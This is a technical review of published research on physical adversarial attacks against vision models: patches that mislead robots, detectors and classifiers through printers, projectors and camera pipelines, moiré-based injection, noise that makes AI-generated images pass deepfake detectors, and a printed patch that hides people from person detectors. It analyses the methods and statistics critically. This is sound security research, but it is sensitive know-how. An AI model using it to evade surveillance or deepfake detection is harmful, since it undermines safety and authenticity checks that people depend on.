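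The robot in the physical trials runs a model that predicts intermediate steps, such as a box around the object to grasp, before the robot moves. The user asked for a carrot, and the patch was meant to make the robot pick up a knife. The patch corrupted at least one intermediate step in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot completed the attacker's task in 5. With so few trials, the true rate of completing the attacker's task could be between about 12% and 62%. Larger patches, used as a tablecloth under the objects, succeeded in 19 of 50 trials in one version and 17 of 50 in another.

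It is unclear how much of this is due to the colour map, because *TRAP* gives no success rate for a patch printed without it. The paper does include pictures in which a simulated scene looks much more like the real photograph with the map than without it. Its defence compares the object the model has boxed with the object the user named, and does not depend on colour. On the model from the physical trials, this check rejected 92.5% of the attacks and accepted 87% of harmless runs.

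An earlier paper, *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019), trained an image-to-image network to learn the whole change from file to photograph, using 200 digital pictures paired with photographs of their prints. One part of the network turns a digital picture into an imitation photograph. Another part is trained to distinguish the imitations from real photographs, and its output is used to make the imitations more realistic. Because the network processes whole pictures, it can learn blur and noise as well as colour. The imitations became more similar to real photographs as the training set grew from 50 to 200 pictures, but hardly improved beyond that.

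Jan and colleagues also added the adversarial pattern to the imitation photograph rather than the clean file, reasoning that a picture that has already lost its fragile detail will lose less the next time. To support this, they printed and photographed 30 pictures four times in succession. The pictures' structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, fell to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42, so the first round did the most damage. The mean squared error supports the theory less well, because it rose by about 1800 in the first round and 1400 in each of the next two, and slowed sharply only in the fourth, when it rose by about 200.

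They tested the method on 102 other pictures and took more than 3000 photographs in all. They report that it beat expectation over transformation and two other methods by a large margin, and that the examples also worked with other printers and cameras.

### Optimising through a real camera

A learned map can be wrong wherever its training photographs were unrepresentative. An attacker can do without the map by testing each version of the pattern in a real photograph.

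An optimiser must calculate how a small change in the pattern would change the model's output, but printing can't be differentiated. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) handles this with a straight-through estimator. To increase the model's error, the optimiser first measures it from a photograph of the actual print. It then calculates how to change the pattern as if printing and photographing had altered nothing, so the direction of each step is only approximate.

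The experiment followed the print-and-photograph test of Kurakin and colleagues, with pixel changes limited to between 2 and 16 levels out of 255. When patterns computed in the usual digital way were printed and photographed, the classifier still labelled the photographs correctly. Patterns computed with the estimator reduced its accuracy on the photographs to zero in many settings. These patterns performed poorly as digital files because they were fitted to this particular printer and camera and relied on the distortion that makes other patterns fail.

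Printing a new version for every correction is slow. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) replaced the printer with a projector. Their system projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, updates the patch according to the detector's response and repeats. The surface, the room light and the camera's processing all affect the photograph, and therefore every update.

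Biton and colleagues tested patches made with the default settings of two published attacks. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch digitally added to the image, and 0.90 with a printed sticker. They attribute much of the printed patches' weaker effect to the colours, and report that on average 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patch and the photographed sticker.

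This percentage is much less informative than it sounds, because it counts every pixel that changed at all, whether by one level or by 200. Biton and colleagues also photographed an unchanged scene several times, at intervals of 30 seconds under constant laboratory conditions. On average, 78.26% of the pixels differed between consecutive photographs, and with one of the three cameras nearly 90% did. Even a perfect print would therefore differ from its digital original in most pixels once a camera had recorded it.

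Their other measurements are better evidence that printing alters the pattern. The largest single-pixel change averaged 221 levels after printing, compared with 75 between photographs of the unchanged scene. But this figure depends on one extreme pixel per picture, and misaligning the sticker and the digital patch by one pixel can produce an equally large difference at a sharp edge. A median colour difference, like the 14.4 that Shrestha and colleagues measured on their chart, is a better measure of how a printer changes a typical colour.

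The projected patches worked far better than the stickers. The YOLOv3 detector's confidence in a model car was 0.96 with the sticker and 0.16 with the projected patch. For a stop sign, it was 1.00 with the sticker and 0 with the projected patch. Outdoors, confidence in a parked car fell from 0.95 to 0.

Learning in the real scene may not have caused the whole improvement, because the projector's light also altered the picture about four times as much as the stickers did, both in total and in the most affected pixel. The comparison lacks two controls that a fair test would include. One would project the digitally computed patch with the same projector, and the other would project an ordinary picture of the same size and brightness, as a counterpart to the size-matched control for decals.

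The attack was also strongest where the detector was already close to failing. In 81 runs with the model car, the median loss of confidence was 0.65% with the camera half a metre away, 15.9% at one metre and 76.5% at one and a half metres. Beyond that distance, the detector did not find the car even without a patch.

A pattern learned this way can adapt to conditions that no simulation contains, but each photograph brings new noise. Outdoors, the detector's confidence fluctuated during the optimisation instead of falling steadily. The attacker must also keep a projector and a camera pointed at an object that stays still. For anything that moves, Biton and colleagues recommend a printed patch.

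## Attacks that fool one camera and not another

A pattern optimised through one camera fits that camera's colours, blur and noise reduction, and may have no effect through another. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan and colleagues made this dependence the goal of the attack. They looked for changes that make a classifier err on images from camera A but do not change its answers on images from camera B, so testing the system with camera B would not reveal the attack.

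Some researchers had proposed using ISP steps such as denoising as a defence. Phan and colleagues argue that an ISP can destroy an adversarial pattern, but can also amplify one or create one from a harmless input. They call an attack "targeted" when it is aimed at a particular camera. "Camera-specific" is clearer, because "targeted" usually means that the attacker chooses the wrong label, which is true of all their attacks.

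### A network that imitates the ISP

Computing an attack requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each input value affects the classifier's error. Phan and colleagues could calculate the gradient for the classifier, but a hardware ISP, like a printer, can't be differentiated. An attacker could approximate the gradient by trial, but Phan and colleagues estimate that this would take a few thousand attempts per image, at about three seconds each. At 3000 attempts, one image would take about two and a half hours.

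They used a proxy ISP instead, adapting a design by Tseng and colleagues. Its first layer demosaics the RAW image by plain averaging. The rest is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to take in a wide area and then restores it to full size, with shortcuts that carry the fine detail across. Phan and colleagues ran 4200 RAW images $x_i$ through the real ISP $h$ and trained the proxy $\tilde h$ to make the average difference between the two outputs small:

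$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert h(x_i) - \tilde h(x_i) \big\rVert_1$$

The proxy's pictures looked like the ISP's, but attacks computed with the proxy often failed on the real chip. The proxy was trained only to match the ISP's pixel values, whereas an attack depends on slopes, which can be badly wrong even when the values match closely. For example, suppose the ISP returns every value unchanged, $h(x) = x$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the proxy returns $\tilde h(x) = x + 0.002 \sin(1000x)$. The error never exceeds 0.002, about half a level out of 255. But the ISP's slope is always 1, while the proxy's is $1 + 2\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative for a third of all inputs, so an attack that follows the sign of the slope would move those values the wrong way.

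Training the proxy on ordinary captures probably makes this worse, because it had no examples of what the ISP does to an adversarial pattern. The ISP's denoising might remove such a pattern.

Phan and colleagues repaired the proxy with a second round of training, on the images they planned to attack:

1. They computed several adversarial versions of each image with the existing proxy, each with a random strength and a random target label.
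2. They ran these versions through the real ISP and recorded the output.
3. They added the new pairs to the images and continued training the proxy on this set.

The resulting local proxy is accurate mainly around these particular images and for changes of about the right size. In one example, the attack was meant to make the classifier label a snowbird as a Shetland sheepdog, and both proxies predicted success. After the real ISP processed the image, the classifier still saw a snowbird with the original proxy's pattern, but with the local proxy's pattern it chose Shetland sheepdog with 89% confidence. Over the whole test, the local proxy raised the success rate by more than 12 percentage points at every perturbation size.

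The attacker therefore needs a copy of the victim's ISP and must use it to process altered versions of the images being attacked. The success rates below are for images the proxy was trained on and would probably be lower for a scene the attacker had never processed.

### Fooling camera A while sparing camera B

Let $f_A(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives for RAW image $x$ after ISP A, and $f_B(x)$ the same after ISP B. Ideally, the perturbation $\delta$ would produce the target label $t$ through A while $f_B(x+\delta)$ stayed exactly equal to $f_B(x)$. Such a strict condition may leave no effective perturbation, so Phan and colleagues turned it into a penalty and minimised

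$$L\big(\hat f_A(x+\delta),\, t\big) + L\big(\hat f_B(x+\delta),\, f_B(x)\big), \qquad |\delta_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every value } j$$

The hats indicate that a local proxy replaces the ISP. $L$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives it. The left-hand term is small when the classifier assigns the target label to camera A's image. The right-hand term compares B's new probabilities with its old ones and is smallest when they are identical, so minimising it helps preserve the classifier's confidence as well as its label. If the attack should leave several cameras unaffected, the sum includes one such term for each.

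The optimiser reduces this sum by projected gradient descent. It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and then alternates between two updates:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\hat f_A(x+\delta), t)\big)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\hat f_B(x+\delta), f_B(x))\big)$$

Each update moves every value up or down by a small step $\alpha$, whichever lowers the error. "Projected" means the method moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

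In a preprint from February 2021, Phan and colleagues added both errors together and took a single step. They later reported that alternating between the two errors works better, without giving a reason. The reason may be that each step uses only the sign of the slope, not its size. Suppose that raising a certain RAW value changes A's error with a slope of 0.5 and B's with a slope of -0.1. The slopes add up to 0.4, so a joint step lowers the value, even though this increases B's error. Alternating steps lower the value and then raise it again, so the perturbation grows mainly where it helps against A without disturbing B. But the table of ISP results is identical in both versions of the paper, so the published numbers don't show how much alternating helps.

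### Changes to the RAW image

The main experiment used 1000 ImageNet pictures and four ISPs. Two were hardware, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2. The other two were simple programs. Both apply white balance and demosaic by averaging, and one also smooths the result with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar. Phan and colleagues photographed the pictures on a monitor, added the perturbation to the RAW file, and ran the file through each ISP and the classifier. They had fine-tuned the classifier on the ISPs' output so that unfamiliar colours alone would not cause errors.

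Each RAW value could change by up to 2000 on a 16-bit scale, about 3% of the full range. Because the tone curve stretches dark values, a change of this size can move a very dark pixel by more than 20 levels out of 255, but a bright one by only about 4.

Each row of the table is the ISP for which Phan and colleagues computed the attack, and each column is the ISP that processed the file. The number before the slash is for an ordinary attack, and the number after it is for a camera-specific one. Where the row and column are the same ISP, both numbers are percentages of images that got the attacker's chosen label. In the other cells, they are percentages of images that got any wrong label.

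| Attack computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Bilateral | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5 / 92.2 | 28.4 / 4.3 | 31.3 / 0.0 | 39.7 / 0.0 |
| Mali C71 | 34.3 / 4.8 | 94.4 / 93.8 | 14.5 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 0.0 |
| Bilateral | 29.8 / 4.7 | 18.9 / 4.5 | 97.3 / 97.3 | 94.3 / 0.0 |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2 / 4.8 | 23.3 / 4.2 | 40.4 / 0.0 | 98.2 / 98.2 |

The ordinary attacks are more informative for anyone who wants a pattern that works on many cameras. They aren't designed to leave other ISPs unaffected, yet most of them fail on those ISPs. An attack on the Mali C71 succeeds 94.4% of the time on that chip but causes an error in only 14.5% to 34.3% of images on the others, even when any error counts as a success.

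The exception is the attack on the bilateral ISP, which also works 94.3% of the time without the filter. An attack computed without the filter works 40.4% of the time when the filter is added. A perturbation that survives smoothing probably also works without it, whereas one computed without the filter may rely on fine variation that the filter removes. However, attacks on heavier processing don't always carry over to lighter processing, since attacks on the two hardware chips did poorly on both simple programs.

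Making the attack camera-specific lowered its success rate on the chosen ISP by at most 1.3 percentage points and cut the errors on the others to below 5%. A stricter measure counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the target label with the chosen ISP, while with every other ISP its label stays the same and its confidence changes by less than 0.15. By this measure, the success rates were 87.6% for the Myriad 2, 88.9% for the Mali C71, and 91.4% and 92.1% for the simple programs. The "92%" in the paper's abstract matches the Myriad 2's rate under the looser measure.

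The output images also give some idea of how the ISPs differ. In one attack on the Myriad 2, the classifier labelled a Japanese spaniel a missile with 95% confidence, but it identified the breed correctly from the other three ISPs' images, with 89% to 95% confidence. All four images contained a similar large-scale disturbance, but the Mali C71 had suppressed it in a black region at the top left.

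Phan and colleagues call this a physical ISP attack because real chips processed real captures. But the perturbation was never in front of the lens, so it is not a physical adversarial example. It could change each photosite separately, including neighbours behind different colour filters, while a lens spreads light from any point over several photosites. An attacker would also need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP. The survey by Kühr and colleagues includes one such study, in which manipulated data is injected into the connection between a camera and its processor. An attacker with that access could replace the whole picture and would hardly need a subtle perturbation.

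### Scenes on a screen

Phan and colleagues tested the attack physically by altering the picture on the monitor and filming it, using their model of the whole camera as the proxy. They compared a commercial Fujinon lens with their simple three-element lens, a plastic Cooke triplet, using the same sensor and the Mali C71 for both. They let the displayed pixels change by up to 20 levels out of 255, rather than the usual 8, because the perturbation weakens on its way into the camera.

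| Lens under attack | Ordinary: success / errors with other lens | Camera-specific: success / errors with other lens | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujinon | 96.7 / 41.4 | 90.7 / 4.5 | 82.6 |
| Cooke triplet | 95.9 / 34.3 | 91.5 / 5.2 | 83.9 |

Sparing the other lens costs more here than sparing another ISP did, about 4 to 6 points.

Phan and colleagues attribute the effect to fine detail. Every lens reduces the contrast of fine patterns, but some reduce it more than others. If one lens preserves 60% of the contrast of a certain stripe pattern and another 10%, stripes of ±20 levels reach the sensor as ±12 through the first and ±2 through the second. The perturbations did have a distinctive scale of detail for each lens. But if one lens is sharper at every scale, this can't be the whole explanation, because any pattern that got through the blurrier lens would also get through the sharper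 one, and the attack could target either lens. The lenses also have very different fields of view, 54° and 25°. Phan and colleagues don't report the distance to the screen, so the displayed picture may have differed in size on the sensor.

The screen test supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract suggests. It shows that a displayed scene can fool a system with one lens but not a system with another. Phan and colleagues reported no displayed scene that fools one ISP but not another behind the same lens, so their evidence for ISP-specific attacks comes entirely from edited RAW files. They also used one sensor throughout, so they did not test the effect of different colour filters, which can let one camera distinguish colours that are metamers for another. They did not vary the lamp or viewpoint, and they fitted each perturbation to one picture on one fixed screen.

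Phan and colleagues tested the screen attack against a defence by Xie and colleagues, a classifier with denoising steps inside the network that was trained on adversarial examples. Xie and colleagues had reported a 26.6% success rate for attacks on it, but the attack through the camera reached up to 58.2%. Phan and colleagues do not call this a failure of the defence, because it was meant for changes of up to 16 levels. The change on the screen stayed within that limit, but the camera, tuned to make attractive pictures, amplified it beyond the limit before it reached the classifier. They suggest training robust classifiers with the ISP included. Zhang, Dong and Heide, in *All You Need is RAW*, later used camera pipelines as a defence.

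### Patterns that appear only in the recording

Fine stripes that look plain grey can also appear in a camera's image as a large, colourful pattern, because they form moiré with the camera's colour filter array.

Take black and white stripes that reach the sensor with a period of 2.1 pixels, in a camera with a Bayer filter, where red and blue filters each repeat every 2 pixels. At some point the white stripes fall on the columns with red filters. Red is then high, blue is low, and green, which has filters in every column, is in between, so the picture is orange. With each stripe pair, the alignment slips by 0.1 pixels. After ten pairs, or 21 pixels, the white stripes fall on the blue filters and the picture is blue. The bands repeat after

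$$\frac{p\,s}{|p - s|} = \frac{2.1 \times 2}{0.1} = 42 \text{ pixels}$$

where $p$ is the period of the stripes and $s$ that of the filters. A person at the same distance may see only an even grey. If the stripes' spacing or position varies across the surface, the bands vary too, so in principle a shape can be plain in the recording and nearly invisible to the eye.

*Moiré Injection Attack (MIA)*, which Xia and Chen presented at the security conference ACSAC in December 2024, exploits the colour filter array to inject a hidden traffic sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) groups it with attacks that require general knowledge of the victim's camera, which an attacker can get from public sources or a reference camera. The paper gives no figures for how MIA performs when the camera changes, but the formula gives reasons to expect that a change would cause problems.

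If a second camera has 25% more pixels across the same view, the stripes have a period of 2.625 pixels, and the bands shrink from 42 pixels to about 8. The bands also depend on the filter layout. Some car cameras use an RCCB mosaic, which replaces the two green filters of the Bayer pattern with clear ones but keeps the red and blue ones, so similar bands should appear. An RCCC mosaic has no blue filters and cannot produce the same colours. A lens that blurs detail at the scale of two pixels erases the stripes before they reach the filters.

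Even with the right camera, the effect depends on distance. If the camera in the example moves 5% further away, the period becomes exactly 2 pixels and the bands disappear into a uniform tint. If it moves 5% closer, the bands shrink to 21 pixels. A car travelling at 50 km/h goes from 20 to 19 metres away in 0.07 seconds, about two frames of ordinary video. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) uses the same sensitivity to distinguish real video from generated video. It places a pair of fine gratings in the scene, so that a microscopic change of viewpoint visibly shifts the bands, which is hard for video generators to imitate.

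An earlier study, *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) by Niu and colleagues, began with photographs of screens. A screen's red, green and blue subpixels interfere with the camera's filters, producing moiré bands that vary with the type and position of the camera. Some of these photographs misled classifiers that had recognised the original files. The attack itself adds an artificial moiré pattern to a digital image, which avoids the problem of alignment but puts no physical object in front of a camera.

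### Camera noise against deepfake detectors

*ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the ISP to make a deepfake detector classify AI-generated pictures as camera photographs.

Their starting point is that noise in a real photograph depends on brightness. Photons arrive at random, so a photosite that collects 100 of them on average typically varies by about 10, and one that collects 10,000 varies by about 100. In generated pictures, according to Zhao and colleagues, the noise is roughly constant. Their method first subtracts some of the fine residue that image generators leave behind. A neural network that can run an ISP in both directions then converts the picture into an imitation RAW image $r$, to which the method adds two kinds of noise:

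$$r' = r + n_p + n_g, \qquad n_p \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, \sigma_p^2 |r|\big), \qquad n_g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, \sigma_g^2\big)$$

The term $n_p$ grows with brightness, as photon noise does, and $n_g$ is the constant noise of the electronics. The method limits the total change, then runs the network forwards to get a finished picture, which spreads the noise. In plain demosaicing, for example, an error at one red photosite also reaches its four direct neighbours at half strength and its diagonal neighbours at a quarter. This produces correlated blotches like those in real photographs.

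On 8000 pictures from eight generators, the method evaded four detectors in 86.6%, 81.5%, 81.2% and 59.1% of cases on average. The attacker had no access to the detectors.

The tests with parts of the method removed only weakly support the explanation. Against the detector SAFE, the attack succeeded 62.7% of the time when Zhao and colleagues added the noise without the ISP network and 81.5% with it. But the version with the ISP network also changed the pictures nearly three times as much, so the gain could come from a stronger disturbance instead of a more realistic one. Running pictures through the ISP network without added noise raised success only from 38.4% to 39.3%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often SAFE misses untouched generated pictures, so it's unclear how much of that 38.4% is due to the attack.

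The brightness-dependent noise, which is supposed to be the mark of a real sensor, contributes little. The rate was 80.6% with constant noise alone and 46.3% with brightness-dependent noise alone, although the pictures changed by about the same amount. A likely reason is the limit on the total change. The standard deviation of the constant noise is more than twelve times that limit, so if both settings use the same scale, the method clips well over 90% of the noise values to the limit. The result is close to randomly adding or subtracting one fixed amount, in bright and dark areas alike.

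ISPCloak depends on the camera processing that its network has learned, but Zhao and colleagues don't name the camera that the network imitates. They state that perturbations made for one camera model remain effective across different sensors, but they didn't test this. Their experiments varied the image generators and detectors, but used a single ISP network and involved no printing or photography. *SpoC* (2021), an earlier method that they cite, adds the traces of a particular camera model to a generated picture so that a detector attributes the picture to that camera model.

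## A patch built to work on six cameras

A camera's processing often destroys an adversarial pattern that was computed without accounting for it, so a defender can try to remove such patterns by processing a picture a second time. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published a defence that converts a finished picture back into an imitation RAW image and then into a colour picture again. Another group later included the same kind of processing in an attack, optimising the patch to survive it.

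### A round trip through RAW

The defence has four steps:

1. A neural network $F$ estimates, from the incoming picture $I'$, the RAW image that a camera would have recorded.
2. A second network $G$, a learned ISP, turns this RAW image into a colour picture.
3. A conventional software ISP $S$ turns the same RAW image into another colour picture.
4. The defence mixes the two pictures and passes the result to the model it protects:

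$$I = 0.7\,G\big(F(I')\big) + 0.3\,S\big(F(I')\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues trained the two networks on 20,000 pairs of RAW images and finished pictures from a phone and a camera, without any adversarial examples. They also trained $F$ to produce the same clean RAW image from copies of the pictures with random noise added, so it learned to remove noise as well. The conventional ISP, $S$, makes the defence harder to attack because even an attacker who knows every detail can't calculate gradients through it, though they can through the two networks.

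The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-101 classifier on ImageNet when the attack may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255 (for BPDA, the size of the change isn't specified). The middle column shows the best of six earlier defences that also transform the picture before classifying it.

| Attack | JPEG compression | Best earlier defence | RAW-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|
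| One coarse step (the "fast" method) | 20.7 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
| Many small steps (PGD) | 21.7 | 50.1 | 66.2 |
| BPDA | 0.1 | 6.4 | 38.9 |

The coarse attack survived the round trip better than the finer one, as it did in Kurakin and colleagues' prints. BPDA, an attack on defences that block gradients, approximates the gradient much as the straight-through estimator does for printing. It reduced the accuracy of the other defences to nearly zero, and the RAW-based defence lost a good part of its accuracy. The RAW-based defence also worked for segmentation and object detection without retraining.

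Most of the protection seems to come from the conversion to RAW, and little from mixing two ISPs. Against the fast method with a limit of 2 levels, accuracy was 64.3% with the conventional ISP alone, 65.4% with the learned ISP alone and 66.0% with the mixture. When Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on artificial RAW images, made by rearranging ordinary pictures and adding noise, accuracy against PGD fell from 66.2% to 47.3%. Training on a second set of real RAW images gave 64.1%, so the advantage doesn't depend on one dataset.

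These results are weak evidence about printed patches, because all of the attacks made very small changes to image files. A printed patch can differ from the clothing behind it by 100 levels or more, and a real ISP has already processed the picture by the time the defence receives it. A filter strong enough to erase such a patch would probably also erase the print on an ordinary T-shirt.

### Optimising against the camera

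Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, cite this defence as evidence that an ISP naturally weakens attacks. They designed the camera-agnostic patch (CAP), a printed patch meant to hide the person carrying it from a detector, whatever camera takes the picture. They had white-box access to the detector, YOLOv5, but treated the cameras as black boxes.

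Their proxy ISP is a U-Net, like the one Phan and colleagues used, but it imitates a software ISP with adjustable settings rather than a particular chip. It takes six numbers as an additional input. According to the project page of Wei and colleagues, these control the gamma, the colour correction matrix, brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, and two kinds of denoising or filtering. White balance and demosaicing are not on the list. Only one number also appears to control the colour correction matrix, which has nine entries, so the proxy can represent only a small part of the colour differences between real cameras.

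The optimisation is a game between the patch $P$ and the six settings $\Theta$:

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\Theta}\; L\Big(g\big(x \oplus f_{ISP}(P;\Theta)\big),\; y\Big)$$

The proxy $f_{ISP}$ processes the patch, and $\oplus$ pastes the result onto a person in the picture $x$. $L$ measures how far the output of the detector $g$ is from the true boxes $y$. The optimiser alternates between changing the patch for 20 steps to increase the error and changing the settings for 20 steps to reduce it, holding the other fixed each time. The attack also includes a non-printability score.

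This differs from expectation over transformation, which optimises for the average. Suppose patch A hides a person in 95%, 90% and 20% of pictures under three camera settings, while patch B does so in 65% under each. Averaging favours A, which has a mean of 68%, but the game favours B because its worst result is 65% instead of 20%.

In practice the game only approximates the worst case. The optimiser adjusts the patch for one group of settings at a time, so a change that helps under the current settings can make the patch fail under earlier ones. Alternating often enough should limit this, but nothing guarantees that the final patch works under every setting.

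Another important difference between the simulation and a real camera is that the proxy processes only the patch, before the optimiser pastes it into the picture. If the settings darken the patch, the person's face and clothes stay as bright as before, a change in contrast that no camera would produce. A real camera also bases some of its settings on the whole scene. The proxy denoises the patch at its full size of 300 by 300 pixels, whereas a camera denoises it at the size it appears on the sensor, which depends on the patch's distance from the camera.

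Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model exposure time, aperture or sensor sensitivity. Exposure can greatly affect colour, because a longer exposure can clip two different reds to the same value, as a colour correction matrix can.

### Why a lower precision can hide fewer people

The digital test used 288 pictures showing 855 people. Wei and colleagues compared CAP with seven earlier patches and a patch of random noise, all at a fifth of the person's height. They ran the detector on the original pictures and on versions processed with four ISP settings. Each cell below gives average precision, then attack success rate, both in per cent. A more effective attack has a lower precision and a higher success rate. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published AdvPatch in 2019, and T-SEA is from 2023.

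| Pictures | Random noise | AdvPatch | T-SEA | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7 / 7.3 | 67.7 / 19.7 | 21.2 / 44.5 | 37.7 / 54.4 |
| ISP 1 | 79.3 / 14.9 | 60.4 / 38.3 | 27.0 / 53.0 | 24.3 / 64.5 |
| ISP 2 | 80.2 / 11.0 | 65.8 / 30.4 | 22.8 / 52.7 | 25.7 / 73.8 |
| ISP 3 | 79.8 / 10.9 | 64.5 / 28.2 | 26.3 / 44.7 | 37.8 / 57.4 |
| ISP 4 | 80.1 / 8.5 | 68.6 / 22.9 | 24.7 / 47.4 | 31.8 / 68.2 |

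T-SEA beats CAP on average precision everywhere except under ISP 1, but CAP always has the higher success rate. The success rate is $1 - TP'/TP$, where $TP$ is the number of people the detector finds without the patch and $TP'$ is the number it finds with it. Average precision also depends on false boxes, because it combines recall, the share of people the detector finds, with precision, the share of its boxes that are correct.

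A patch can therefore greatly lower the average precision without hiding anyone. In a test with ten people, a patch that hides four of them and causes no false boxes gives an average precision of 60% and a success rate of 40%. A patch that hides nobody but makes the detector draw ten false boxes, with higher confidence than the ten correct ones, gives an average precision of 50% in the usual calculation and a success rate of zero. Wei and colleagues found many such extra boxes in the pictures with T-SEA. The success rate is the right measure for someone who wants to avoid detection.

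In the table, the success rate is higher than on the original pictures in 35 of the 36 combinations of nine patches and four settings. This doesn't support the premise that camera processing weakens attacks. Some of the increase is probably because the processed pictures are harder for the detector in general, since even random noise "succeeded" more often.

CAP is also stronger than the other patches, but no steadier. Its success rate varies by 19 points, about as much as AdvPatch's and more than twice as much as T-SEA's. The game is meant to improve the worst result, though, and CAP's worst, 54.4%, is slightly better than T-SEA's best.

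### Two cameras and four phones

For the physical test, one person carried a printed patch while another stood nearby without one, as a control. Wei and colleagues photographed them with a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones, made by Apple, Xiaomi (a Redmi), Huawei and Samsung. For each patch, they took five pictures per camera in each of four sessions, which gave 20 pictures per camera and 120 in total. They counted each picture as a success for the attack if the detector drew no box on the person with the patch.

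They tested CAP, three comparison patches and two reduced versions of CAP. One reduced version leaves out the ISP model, and the other keeps it but draws the six settings at random, which amounts to expectation over transformation for the camera. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
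| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| CAP without ISP model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| CAP with random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| CAP with worst-case settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

T-SEA's success rate fell from about 50% in the digital test to almost nothing in the physical test, partly because the two tests counted detections differently. In the digital test, a box counted as a detection only if it overlapped the person's true box by at least 60%. A person with a box around only the legs therefore counted as hidden in the digital test but as detected in the physical test.

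The confidence threshold also changed in the attacker's favour. The digital test counted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, while the project page gives a threshold of 0.25 for the experiments with real cameras. The two sets of rates are therefore not comparable, and the change may explain why CAP did better on photographs than on edited files, the reverse of the usual pattern.

### What the game contributed

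The most surprising result is that CAP without the ISP model reached 70.0%, against 17.5% for AdvPatch, although neither patch was optimised to account for the camera's processing. About two thirds of full CAP's advantage over AdvPatch must come from something other than modelling that processing. AdvPatch is older than YOLOv5, and Wei and colleagues say that they made the patches the same size, but not that they recomputed the older ones against their own detector. If they used the published AdvPatch, it had been optimised for a different model, while CAP was optimised for the one under attack.

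The game raised the average success rate from 70.0% to 95.8%, or from 84 to 115 of the 120 pictures. Varying the settings at random did not raise it. The version with random settings succeeded in two fewer pictures than the no-ISP version, and its rates varied just as much between cameras, by 30 points. Wei and colleagues still describe it as the better of the two reduced versions, based on detector confidence in example pictures. In one scene, the detector's confidence in the person with the no-ISP patch was 0.92 on the Redmi and below 0.25 on the iPhone.

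A difference of two pictures in 120 can't show that random variation is useless. Even if every picture were an independent trial, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 10. In the digital test, random variation did help, lowering the detector's average precision from 52.8% to 45.5%.

Random settings may do so little partly because they rarely combine several unfavourable values. If a fifth of each setting's range is unfavourable, the probability that a random draw makes all six settings unfavourable is $0.2^6$, or about one in 16,000. The game searches for such combinations directly.

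It is less clear that the game made the patch insensitive to cameras in particular, because the patch was also stronger where there was no camera variation to overcome. On original pictures, with no simulated ISP, the detector's average precision was 52.8% with the no-ISP patch and 37.7% with the full CAP. Perhaps a patch that has to work after unfavourable processing ends up with a larger margin everywhere.

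### How much 20 pictures can show

With 19 successes in 20 independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 86%, by the same calculation as the bound for zero successes. The difference between CAP's 90% on the Redmi and its 100% on the iPhone and the Huawei is therefore too small to show that CAP works better on some phones than on others.

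The same problem affects the main argument for the method, that other patches work on some cameras and not on others. AdvPatch succeeded in 4, 7, 0, 2, 4 and 4 of the 20 pictures per camera. If the camera made no difference and the pictures were independent, counts this uneven would still occur roughly one time in ten. The differences between cameras for the two reduced versions of CAP are even easier to explain by chance. The example with confidences of 0.92 and below 0.25 suggests that the camera matters, as do the much larger experiments by Phan and colleagues. But this test is far better evidence that CAP raises the success rate than that it makes the rate more even across cameras.

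The pictures are not independent either, because the five from one camera in one session have the same light, the same place and probably nearly the same pose. At the extreme, if all five always gave the same result, there would be only 24 trials per patch, and the success rates of 95.8% and 70.0% would correspond to 23 and 17 successes. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

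Wei and colleagues also printed only one patch for each version. Running the same optimisation from a different random start might give a better or worse patch, and the test can't separate this variation from the effect of the game. The effect of Shrestha and colleagues' vehicle decals looked much more uniform in results from one start than in results from three.

The choice of viewpoints also limits the result. *AdvScene* reconstructs real scenes in 3D, adds a finished patch and renders the scene from many positions. In its tests, patches that succeeded from one viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Wei and colleagues rightly kept the scene the same across cameras to isolate the camera's effect, but a few scenes can't show how well CAP's 95.8% holds at other distances and angles.

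All six devices are also consumer products that process pictures to look good to people. In slides from October 2024, Wei and colleagues list their future work as industrial and surveillance cameras, a simulation of the lens, and attacks on other detectors. Surveillance cameras would be the most relevant test for a patch against person detection.

### Later tests by other researchers

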